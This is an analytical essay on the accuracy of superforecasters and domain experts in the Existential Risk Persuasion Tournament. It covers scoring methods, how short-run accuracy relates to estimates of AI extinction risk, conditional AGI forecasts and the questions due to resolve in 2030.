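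Epoch AI found the same mistake in a later set of forecasts. Participants underestimated the 2025 score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Based on some participants' explanations, Epoch AI suggested that they had thought about how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in scores. They also overestimated companies' reluctance to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills.

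Participants' lack of knowledge about AI probably mattered too. One superforecaster saw no one in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought FRI had chosen its experts because they had respectable publications on a relevant subject. Another participant thought most of the people worried about AI understood the technology only superficially. These are two people's impressions, and FRI did count 32 AI experts, but an expert on AI policy or AI risk may not follow the latest results on the MATH benchmark.

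Better recruitment might not have solved this. A critic of the tournament argued that the people best able to predict AI progress work at the leading companies, where much of what they know is secret. The participant who had seen GPT-4's MMLU score in advance is an example. The critic suggested extrapolating spending, chip prices and scaling laws instead, then guessing what they implied for performance on particular tasks. That would have helped forecasters get the direction right, but their estimates for particular tasks would still have been uncertain.

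Superforecasters' experience may have been of limited use here. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarizes earlier research as showing that skill in one subject does not necessarily carry over to another, and that specialists often forecast poorly in their own fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more favorable to specialists, concluding from Steinhardt's work that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark results. The evidence for that improvement is weak because it comes from two benchmarks and relies heavily on Steinhardt's own forecasts.

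Later forecasts largely avoided this error. Among the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median was about right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. It was fairly close for OSWorld, a test of using a computer. Cybench was the exception. These forecasters had seen two more years of rapid progress than the XPT's participants had, and they no longer had to predict its start.

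## Overall accuracy on the 38 resolved questions

Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy across all 38 resolved questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and on at least two of them the experts did worse than the superforecasters.

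### Putting unlike questions on one scale

Those two were the climate technology questions, about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air. The answers for 2024 were $7.50 per kilogram and 0.01 million tons. Under the quantile loss, the penalty for a median forecast is half its distance from the answer:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
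| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen, median forecast per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Loss in dollars | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Air capture, median forecast in millions of tons | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Loss in millions of tons | 0.155 | 0.295 |
| Loss in tons | 155,000 | 295,000 |

If FRI had averaged these losses as they stand, hydrogen would have mattered more than air capture when FRI counted in millions of tons, and hardly at all when it counted in tons. A yes-or-no question, where the Brier score can't exceed 1, would have vanished next to 155,000. The usual remedy is to standardize, which means comparing each forecaster with the others who answered the same question:

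standardized score = (average loss on the question − forecaster's loss) ÷ standard deviation of the losses on the question

A score of +1 means the forecaster did one standard deviation better than average on a question, whatever the question's units. A forecaster's overall score is their average across all the questions they answered. FRI reports its results in standard deviations, the unit this method produces, but its summary of the report does not include the exact formula or how missing answers were treated.

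Missing answers matter because FRI gave each participant only a random selection of the smaller questions. Suppose Clara answers just one question and gives an unlikely event a 6% chance. It does not happen, so her Brier score is 0.0036. David also answers just one, about an event with roughly even odds, and scores 0.20. Clara's raw score looks more than 50 times better. But if the other participants averaged 0.001 on her question and 0.25 on his, she did worse than they did and he did better. Standardizing corrects for the difference in difficulty.

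Standardizing the scores doesn't correct for luck. If standardized scores were pure chance, the average of 25 answers would have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average of four answers would have one of 0.5. The top and bottom of the ranking would then be mostly people who had answered few questions. Statisticians can deal with this by estimating the missing answers, or by fitting a model that separates question difficulty from forecaster skill and pulls scores based on few answers toward the average.

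The expert group in these results also differs from the one in some earlier comparisons. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, "expert" covers domain experts, experts in other fields and people who study existential risk in general. For the accuracy comparison, FRI counted experts' forecasts only within their own domain, so a nuclear specialist's forecast about the MATH benchmark doesn't count toward the domain experts' result. That result therefore combines forecasts from separate groups, such as AI specialists and climate specialists, and FRI had recruited only nine climate specialists.

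### How close the groups were

The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the report described the result for superforecasters and experts as "overall performance parity."

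The two groups may still have differed in skill. Seventy-two superforecasters and 39 experts finished the tournament, so the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of about 0.2. Even if the measured difference was almost zero, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.4 in either direction. The uncertainty is larger still because everyone forecast the same events, so an unusual run of outcomes would have helped or hurt a whole group at once.

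Both groups were far more accurate than the public. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which FRI compares to the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. This gap is ten times as large as the one between the participant groups. However, it doesn't measure skill alone, because XPT participants had volunteered and had months to work on their forecasts, teammates to correct them and prizes to win.

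The combined forecasts of ordinary people can still do well. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people. The public's median forecast once ranked second on it, behind superforecasters and ahead of every language model, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A year later, the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd because the models had improved.

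### Where the experts lost ground

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts underestimated the price of hydrogen by $4 and the superforecasters by $3. For air capture, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

Optimism about these technologies usually rests on a feedback loop that Atouife (2024) describes. Government support pays for the first plants, companies learn to build them more cheaply, and lower costs lead to more building. Hydrogen and air capture had both received substantial support, and the loop may well work in time, but these forecasts covered only about two years.

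If hydrogen already cost $7.50 in 2022 and each doubling of total production cut the cost by 15% (both numbers are assumptions), getting to $4.50 would require about nine times as much total production, and getting to $3.50 about 26 times as much. Electricity is also a large part of the cost, and building more hydrogen plants doesn't make electricity cheaper. Some forecasters may instead have started from too low an estimate of the current price, the same kind of mistake that participants made about GPT-4's training cost.

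The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI too. They were more accurate than the superforecasters where technology moved quickly and less accurate where it moved slowly. So some of their lead on AI may come from a general tendency to expect change in their own field, rather than from knowing more about AI. I think this is plausible but weakly supported, since the AI and climate experts were different people and the climate evidence comes from only two questions.

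### How a lead on AI fits with parity overall

The four AI results that FRI highlighted make up about a tenth of the 38 questions. If the experts led by one full standard deviation on each of them and tied on everything else, their average would rise by

4 × 1 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.105

Small losses elsewhere would cancel that. In the table, a positive number means the experts did better:

| Four AI questions | Two climate questions | Other 32 questions | Overall average |
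| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.11 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.05 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

A disadvantage of 0.06 on the remaining questions is too small to notice, but combined with the results on the climate questions, it cancels a large lead on AI.

This calculation uses the spread of scores on a single question as its unit. FRI's comparison of 1.82 standard deviations with the 3rd percentile suggests that its unit is the spread of participants' overall scores, which is smaller because good and bad luck partly cancel over many questions. If the overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 on the single-question scale, a lead of 0.105 would be 0.26 standard deviations in FRI's results, more than the gap between the best and worst groups. In that case, either the experts' lead on AI was well below one standard deviation or they fell behind on many other questions.

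### Losing to two simple rules

Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple algorithms. One, the no-change forecast, predicts that a quantity will stay where it is and that an event that hasn't happened won't happen. The other, trend extrapolation, projects the recent rate of change forward. FRI attributes this result to many of the questions being about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

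For an unlikely event, the no-change forecast is 0%, which gets a perfect Brier score if the event doesn't happen. Suppose the true chance is 2%. A forecaster who knows this has an expected score of 0.0196, compared with 0.0200 for the no-change forecast, so knowing the true chance barely helps. With ten independent questions like this, there is an 82% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the no-change forecast beats the well-informed forecaster on all ten.

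Standardizing each question can make the problem worse. Rare events barely count in a plain average of Brier scores, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences until they count as much as the differences on MATH. Suppose half the forecasters give an event 1% and the other half give it 5%:

| | Said 1% | Said 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score if it does not happen | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
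| Standardized score if it does not happen | +1 | −1 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.9801 | 0.9025 |
| Standardized score if it happens | −1 | +1 |

If the true chance is 5%, the second group is right and has the better expected Brier score. But the first group has an average standardized score of +0.90, because it gets +1 in 95% of cases and −1 in 5%. Standardizing this way encourages people to give low forecasts for anything improbable, whereas the Brier score itself encourages honest forecasts. To the extent that FRI standardized question by question, its results favor participants who put unlikely events near zero, whether or not those forecasts were justified.

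Slow-moving quantities are hard to forecast for a different reason, which is that a hunch can add error without adding information. If a quantity is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit next year, a no-change forecast always misses by 1, so its average squared error is 1. A forecaster with a hunch that the quantity will rise by half a unit misses by either 0.5 or 1.5, for an average squared error of 1.25. If the quantity has been rising steadily, extrapolating the trend has the same advantage over predicting a turn.

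For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for air capture was off by 0.31 million tons. The no-change forecast was off by at most 0.01 million tons, unless machines captured more in 2022 than in 2024.

The no-change forecast did very badly on the AI benchmarks. On MATH, it missed by almost 45 percentage points, judging by the Metaculus result of 94.8%, while the AI experts' median missed by about 15. Trend extrapolation did much better than either. The best score had risen from about 7% to 50.3% in a year and a half, and a straight line through those points reaches the maximum of 100% in early 2024, about five points too high. (FRI may have calculated its trends differently.) The no-change forecast's good overall result must therefore have come from other questions.

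Forecasters often do worse than such simple rules. The journal *Foresight* reported that surprisingly few participants in VN1, a 2024 forecasting competition, beat the no-change forecast, even though some well-known machine learning methods did well. Economists routinely compare forecasts with simple rules because a forecast that can't beat one adds little. For example, Dixon's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* compares three decades of forecasts by a British economic institute with a random walk, a type of no-change forecast, and with several statistical models.

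These results do not make the no-change forecast a good guide to the year 2100. Among the nuclear proliferation forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored, it did as well as the specialists over five years but much worse over 25. More can change over a longer period, and a forecast of no change will miss every change that occurs.

### What the median added

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to any particular group did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

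The median helps when people err in different directions. Suppose three people forecast hydrogen at $5, $7 and $11, and the answer is $7.50. They miss by an average of about $2.17, while their median misses by only $0.50. If they instead forecast $3, $4.50 and $6, all three are too low, so their errors don't cancel out, and the average miss and the median's miss are both $3.

In the XPT, aggregation helped least on the questions with the most surprising outcomes. The group medians were too low on AI benchmarks and too high on air capture because most participants had made the same mistake. Most of the benefit of aggregation probably came from questions where a few people had given careless or eccentric answers.

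This also makes the comparison between experts and superforecasters less important in practice. Someone who needs a two-year forecast would gain much more from using the median of either group than from choosing the more accurate group and asking one of its members. If a usable trend exists, they should look at it first.

### Choosing questions that can tell forecasters apart

Tetlock and two co-authors argued in 2012 for concentrating on questions of middling difficulty, where the probability beforehand is between 10% and 90%, according to *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*. The arithmetic of the Brier score supports them. Suppose one forecaster knows the true chance q of each event and another always says p. For the first to lead by two standard errors takes about

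number of questions = 16 × q(1 − q) ÷ (q − p)²

| True chance | Mistaken forecast | Independent questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 43 |
| 60% | 40% | 96 |
| 3% | 1% | about 1,200 |

Even if all 38 questions had been independent and moderately difficult, they would barely have been enough to identify a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 30 percentage points. Many were about unlikely events and could reveal almost nothing about accuracy. The AI questions were among the more informative, since both groups gave the four results average probabilities of roughly 10% or more.

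FRI asked about unlikely events because it chose questions for their connection to catastrophe, and most steps toward a catastrophe are unlikely in any two-year period. Without such questions, a forecaster could also do well on the test while giving every improbable disaster a 10% chance. The main dispute about AI extinction is whether the chance is nearer 0.4% or 3%, and being able to tell 40% from 60% may not help much with that.

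FRI could more easily report accuracy separately for each subject, since the total depends so much on the mix of questions. The experts would probably have come out ahead if 20 of the 38 questions had been about AI benchmarks, but they might have come out behind if 20 had been about climate technologies. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) describes a much larger study with a similar problem, covering about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Splitting a million questions by area still leaves plenty in each, whereas splitting 38 leaves only a handful per subject, too few to rank individual forecasters.

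## What short-run accuracy says about estimates of risk by 2100

Short-run accuracy had no clear connection with whether participants gave low or high chances of extinction, so it gave FRI no reason to trust one side over the other.

### The quartile test

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each estimate, which would be zero if more accurate participants tended to give neither higher nor lower estimates than others. FRI reported that every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. It concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

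Superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate overall, although their estimates of extinction risk differed sixfold. The difference between the groups therefore added almost nothing to the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk. Any link could only have come from differences within the groups.

FRI calculated a correlation for each of several risks, but these aren't independent tests. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, so someone who worried about AI was also more likely to worry about pathogens or nuclear war.

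FRI's summary doesn't give a separate result for the AI questions or show whether participants with high reciprocal scores, who best predicted other people's forecasts, were more accurate about real events. Those participants gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of experts by reciprocal score put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. If high scorers were also more accurate on the resolved questions, that would be some support for low estimates, but the link might be too weak to show up in FRI's test. For example, if reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy and −0.4 with estimates of risk, and nothing else connected accuracy to those estimates, their correlation would be only 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16.

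### How strong a link could the test have found?

With 169 participants, a correlation has to be more than about 0.15 from zero to be statistically significant. If FRI could score only the 111 people who finished, the threshold rises to 0.19. For the 39 experts among them, it is 0.32.

Luck makes a link harder to find because it shrinks the measured correlation. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from lasting differences between people, and

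measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

Suppose each participant answered 25 questions. As calculated earlier, luck alone would give their average scores a standard deviation of 0.2. If real differences in skill have a standard deviation of 0.13, the reliability of the scores is 0.13² ÷ (0.13² + 0.2²), or about 0.3. Even if the risk estimates contain no noise, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16, which is barely above the threshold for 169 people and below the threshold for 111.

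The table shows how often a test like this would find a real link, assuming the same reliability of 0.3.

| True correlation | Measured correlation, on average | Chance of a significant result with 169 people | With 111 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 57% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 95% | 83% |

Even a true correlation of 0.3 could matter a lot here, because participants' estimates of extinction varied so widely. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so that someone at the 84th percentile gives ten times the median estimate. The typical estimates of the most and least skilled quarters of participants would then differ almost sixfold. That is close to the eightfold gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI.

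FRI had to sort people by their noisy scores rather than by their true skill. Sorted that way, the top and bottom quartiles would differ by a factor of about 2.6. With 42 people in each quartile, chance alone could easily make two medians differ by a factor of up to 3.4. So FRI's comparison might have missed even a link worth acting on.

### No evidence of a link, or evidence of no link?

FRI found no evidence of a link between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100. That is weaker than evidence that no link exists, but it is still some evidence against one. How much depends on how strong the link was supposed to be and how close the correlations were to zero.

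FRI's result is good evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100, weaker evidence against a moderate one, and almost no evidence against a weak one. With the assumed reliability, a measured correlation of exactly zero among 169 people would be about ten times as likely if there were no link as if the true correlation were 0.3. A measured correlation of 0.05 in the direction of the link would be only 2.5 times as likely with no link as with a true correlation of 0.3. Even a measured correlation of exactly zero would be only 1.3 times as likely with no link as with a true correlation of 0.1.

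A larger tournament, with about 290 participants, would have an 80% chance of detecting a measured correlation of 0.16. More questions would also help, but raising the reliability from 0.3 to 0.8 would take roughly 350 questions instead of 38.

### Why a link on AI might not appear in the total

Someone interested in AI risk might expect accuracy about AI to matter more than accuracy about hydrogen prices. The four AI results that FRI highlighted were only four of the 38 questions. Suppose accuracy on those four had a measured correlation of 0.3 with estimates of AI risk, and accuracy on the other 34 had none. If every question contributes equally and independently, the correlation with the overall score is

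0.3 × √(4 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.10

This is too small to be significant. A correlation of −0.1 on the other 34 questions would bring the total to zero. That is plausible, since the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology. Testing the AI questions alone would remove this problem, but luck would affect the scores even more with so few questions. Several of the results may also reflect the same surprise.

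The participants' short-run forecasts may also have been too similar to reveal a link between accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI differed from the others only in their long-range forecasts. Two people who give the same forecasts for 2024 get the same score, however much they disagree about 2100, so for these participants a correlation near zero was likely whether or not their concerns were justified.

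A larger survey about AI progress in 2025 had a similar result. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group averaged −0.014 on five benchmark questions, and the second averaged 0.059. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39) and was tiny compared with the range of scores on the leaderboard, about −6 to 2.

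That survey had 421 participants, but it can't replace the missing comparison between worried and unworried people. Three-quarters of its participants put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. It also compared people by when they expected the machines to arrive rather than by their estimates of risk. Forecasters who expected them earlier had tended to predict higher scores, but the actual scores fell on both sides of the median, so neither group was much more accurate. In the XPT, the AI results were higher than both of its groups expected, so the forecasters who had predicted the fastest progress were more accurate.

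### The case that the AI misses matter

The superforecasters gave AI a lower chance of causing extinction than the experts did, and they also underestimated AI progress more. Their median year for an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, ten years too late. They expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. If they thought the risk was low partly because they expected slow progress, the evidence of faster progress should raise their estimate.

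This argument is stronger than the general inference from short-run skill to long-run skill, which requires good forecasters to stay good for 78 years. This argument requires only that the same belief, that AI will progress slowly, contributed to both the misses and the low estimates of risk.

How much the mistake affects long-run forecasts depends on its source. Some teams started from too low a figure for current training costs. At the growth rate implied by the superforecasters' 2024 forecast, that error puts a forecast about three years behind, which hardly matters for 2100. An error in the growth rate, however, gets worse every year. The superforecasters probably made both kinds of error, since they also expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2024.

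A forecasting error over two years could also be a poor guide to what happens over several decades. Tetlock and colleagues describe the common view that predictability declines over time because noise compounds, as when tiny errors in the starting data ruin a weather simulation. Wars, laws and new inventions could change the course of AI many times before 2100. This is a reason to doubt any long-run forecast, including one that assumes the recent pace of AI progress will continue.

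Benchmark scores may also have little to do with when AI transforms the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that comparable AI is still decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think can be learned from benchmarks about progress toward such AI. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every test score correctly and still expect slow change. Bad forecasts of test scores therefore count against the superforecasters' dates only to the extent that similar reasoning produced both.

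### What happens when both groups assume AGI

In its survey after the tournament, FRI also asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. In separate questions, it asked them to assume transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year.

The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of the people who took the survey. Their medians were somewhat lower than those for all superforecasters (0.38%) and all AI experts (3%).

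| Chance of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples if AGI is assumed to arrive by 2070, and the experts' estimate triples. The ratio between the groups falls only from about nine to six, and the gap grows from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If the groups disagreed only about whether AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimates in the second row would be equal.

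The groups' estimates are closer when they assume transformative AI, because the experts' estimate rises only to 3%. Some experts may have taken very fast growth as a sign that people had learned to control AI, as some participants in the later adversarial collaboration did. With so few experts, the difference between their estimates of 6% and 3% could also be due to chance.

The estimates for 2200 suggest that the groups imagined different dangers. If a superforecaster expects AGI in 2055 and a constant yearly risk afterward, a total risk of 1% by 2100 grows to 3.2% by 2200, close to the superforecasters' actual answer of 3%. The experts added only one percentage point between 2100 and 2200, which fits a belief that the first decades after AGI are the most dangerous.

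The superforecasters seem to think that earlier AGI would add years of exposure to the risk but would not cause a sudden crisis. In the same example, moving AGI's arrival from 2055 to 2030 raises the risk by 2100 from 1% to about 1.5%, which is still far below the experts' estimate of 6%.

### How much should a superforecaster's estimate rise?

Nobody has certainty about AGI, so a forecaster has to combine the two possibilities:

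P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

Take an invented superforecaster, Rosa, who gives exactly her group's median answers. She puts AGI by 2070 at 13%, extinction caused by AI at 0.225%, and extinction assuming AGI at 1%. The formula then requires a risk of about 0.11% without AGI by 2070, which could come from AGI that arrives later or from less capable AI. This is how her estimate changes if recent progress persuades her that AGI is more likely:

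| Rosa's chance of AGI by 2070 | Her chance of extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| 13% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 0.91% |

Even at 90%, her estimate is still below the experts' original 2%. To agree with them, she would also have to change her mind about what happens after AGI arrives.

Rosa is only an illustration, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 20%, 1% and 2%, respectively. Multiplying the medians gives 50% × 2% = 1%. But multiplying each person's two estimates gives 2%, 0.5% and 1.8%, with a median of 1.8%.

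The experts' median forecasts seem to conflict. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance of extinction overall and a 6% chance if AGI arrives by 2070 could consistently give AGI by 2070 at most a one-in-three chance. Yet the AI experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, and so may combining medians from different people.

The wording of the questions raises a more serious doubt. In the tournament, FRI asked about extinction caused by AI. In the survey, it told participants to assume AGI and asked for "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause. The answers could therefore include extinction from nuclear war or pandemics.

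The superforecasters' 1% assuming AGI matches their tournament estimate for extinction from any cause, and the experts' 6% matches the tournament's figure for all domain experts. If participants took the survey question literally, the assumption of AGI might not have raised their estimates at all. Most of them probably understood that FRI was interested in AI, but the fourfold increase may be partly due to the wording.

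### Does knowing about AI help with predicting extinction?

Some readers of the tournament's results argued that whether AI will cause human extinction is partly a question about conflict, because people would probably notice a dangerous system and fight back. In their view, AI specialists have no special knowledge of how that fight would go, and the question is closer to those on which superforecasters earned their records. These readers would trust the experts about next year's models but not about whether an AI could defeat all the world's armies.

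One team in the tournament expected several nuclear-armed countries to try to stop a hostile AI. Another team thought that forecasters tend to underestimate defense when they have no base rate. For example, AI might help someone design a biological weapon, but it might also make countermeasures easier to develop.

Some of the people most worried about AI based their forecasts of its risk partly on the likelihood of war. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that one of the concerned group's strongest cruxes was whether major powers would declare war on each other by 2030 and fight for at least a year. He suggested that the group thought a war would speed up investment in AI.

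However, a superforecaster's record in geopolitics may not help much with a kind of conflict that has no precedent. The nuclear specialists also put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' estimate. So knowing more about conflict doesn't reliably lead people to low estimates, although those specialists may have chosen their field because they were worried.

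The pace of AI progress also affects how well people can respond, because governments need time to write rules and researchers to find out how a system fails. A forecaster who expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 may have counted on several more years for this work. Underestimating AI progress therefore weakens some of the reasons for expecting a good defense, even if it isn't evidence about who would win a conflict between people and AI.

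### Were the experts simply more worried people?

Since many of the experts had chosen to work on existential risk, their high estimates may have come before their expertise.

Suppose 100 AI researchers know the technology equally well, and the ten most worried start studying extinction and join the tournament. They would predict benchmark scores as well as the other 90 and might well beat the superforecasters, but their estimates of extinction risk would be much higher than the typical researcher's. Their accuracy on benchmarks would be a reason to listen to all 100 researchers, but not to favor the ten who joined.

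Even with selection for concern, the experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, who still have to explain why they expected less. But that selection weakens the inference from the experts' better forecasts of AI progress to their specific estimate of extinction risk.

Some of the disagreement probably isn't about AI. Karger thought the groups might differ in how fragile they believe the world is, or in how much they trust governments to respond well. When both groups assume that AGI is developed, a sixfold difference remains. That is about the same as their difference on extinction from any cause, and close to their difference on nuclear extinction. The similarity could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the experts were generally more pessimistic about dangers that people create. Faster progress on benchmarks would not settle that kind of disagreement.

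The adversarial collaboration supports this explanation. Its two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100, but they still disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe. Karger cautioned that the groups may have had different levels of AI ability in mind when they agreed.

### What an outside observer could do with the AI results

An observer who trusts the AI experts and the superforecasters equally might average their tournament estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, and get about 1.7%. The AI results give the observer a reason to trust the experts more. As calculated earlier, they raise the odds that the experts understood AI progress better by a factor of between 4 and 65, probably much closer to 4.

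| How the observer treats the AI results | Weight on the experts | Chance of AI extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores them | 50% | 1.7% |
| Multiplies the odds by 4 | 80% | 2.5% |
| Multiplies the odds by 65 | 98% | 3.0% |

The estimates in the last two rows depend on the assumption that the group with the better view of AI progress also has the better view of extinction. If the observer gives that assumption only a 50% chance of being true, and would keep the original weights if it is false, a factor of 4 raises the estimate to 2.1% instead of 2.5%.

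Changing the weights can't double the estimate, because the experts' 3% already accounts for most of the original average. Assuming that AGI will arrive by 2070 could have a larger effect. Among respondents to FRI's survey, that assumption raises the equal-weight average from 1.1% to 3.5%, if their answers were about extinction caused by AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress, which may be a better reason for both to raise their estimates than for an observer to favor one group.

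## The questions due in 2030, as they stand in December 2026

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. FRI will then score forecasts made about eight years ahead, compared with about two years for most of the first batch. A few of the answers are already nearly certain, but others may never be clear because they depend on one man's opinion or on a test that nobody has much reason to run.

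### Nick Bostrom's opinion

One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* described how AI might become smarter than people, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Relying on Bostrom's word spares FRI from having to define AGI, but the answer then depends on his definition, which he may change. Hadshar gives these median forecasts:

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
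| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The AI experts put the chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. If he does, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the experts' view by nine. If he doesn't, the odds in favor of the superforecasters' view rise by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The 9% is shaky because it is the median of five people's forecasts, and the spread of those forecasts roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%.

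Participants don't seem to have thought much about Bostrom himself. He was born in 1973 and will turn 77 in 2050, yet the superforecasters' estimate rises by 54 percentage points after that year. They probably treated his name as a stand-in for the arrival of AGI, though their 20.5% by 2050 is higher than the 13% they gave in FRI's survey for AGI by 2070. One team did consider him, and listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles.

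In September 2025, Bostrom thought the world appeared to be "on the track towards" AGI, according to *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). A year later, NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) reported his view that AI agents have human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". In November 2026 he said that advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

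None of these remarks clearly settles the question. Being on the way to AGI implies not having reached it, and consciousness is different from general intelligence. But someone who believes AI agents are conscious in a human-like way may not need much more persuading that AGI exists, and Bostrom has four more years. The superforecasters' 1% now looks much too low to me.

He could also set a high standard, as some people who expect very fast progress do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack some basic learning abilities.

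### The date of advanced AI

In its question about advanced AI, FRI asks when the first unified system that meets all four written criteria will be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". Somebody has to check whether a system meets them.

| Criterion | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test | No well-known test of this length |
| Answer questions well across many fields | Met: o1 scored about 92% on MMLU in 2024 |
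| Solve interview-level APPS coding problems | Almost certainly met, judging by harder tests |
| Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play | No well-known test of a leading general-purpose model |

The coding evidence is indirect. By the end of 2025, the best model solved 81% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports a best score of 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks on which a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. A system that can do these tasks should have little trouble with interview questions.

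The Turing test question is harder to assess. A skilled judge would have two hours to look for gaps in memory, inconsistent stories and odd mistakes. Companies usually train their assistants to admit to being AI, so somebody would have to prepare a model specially for the test.

*Montezuma's Revenge* tests how quickly a system learns. The player must make many correct moves in a row before earning any points, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who is known for expecting slow progress, predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store. Such a system could presumably finish *Montezuma's Revenge*, but someone would still have to show that it needed no more than 100 hours of practice.

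Some teams saw this problem in 2022. One pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four skills, so the question might not resolve until a much more capable system had them as a by-product. Even then, its developers might not bother to demonstrate the game. Another noted that researchers might choose a different game. FRI could avoid an undeserved "not yet" by paying for the two missing tests itself.

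The superforecasters' 90% range for the date of a qualifying system started in 2035, so they put the chance of one by 2030 below 5%. The experts' range started in 2029. When the tournament closed, Metaculus's median date was 2028 for an easier set of criteria and 2040 for a harder one, both well before the superforecasters' median of 2060.

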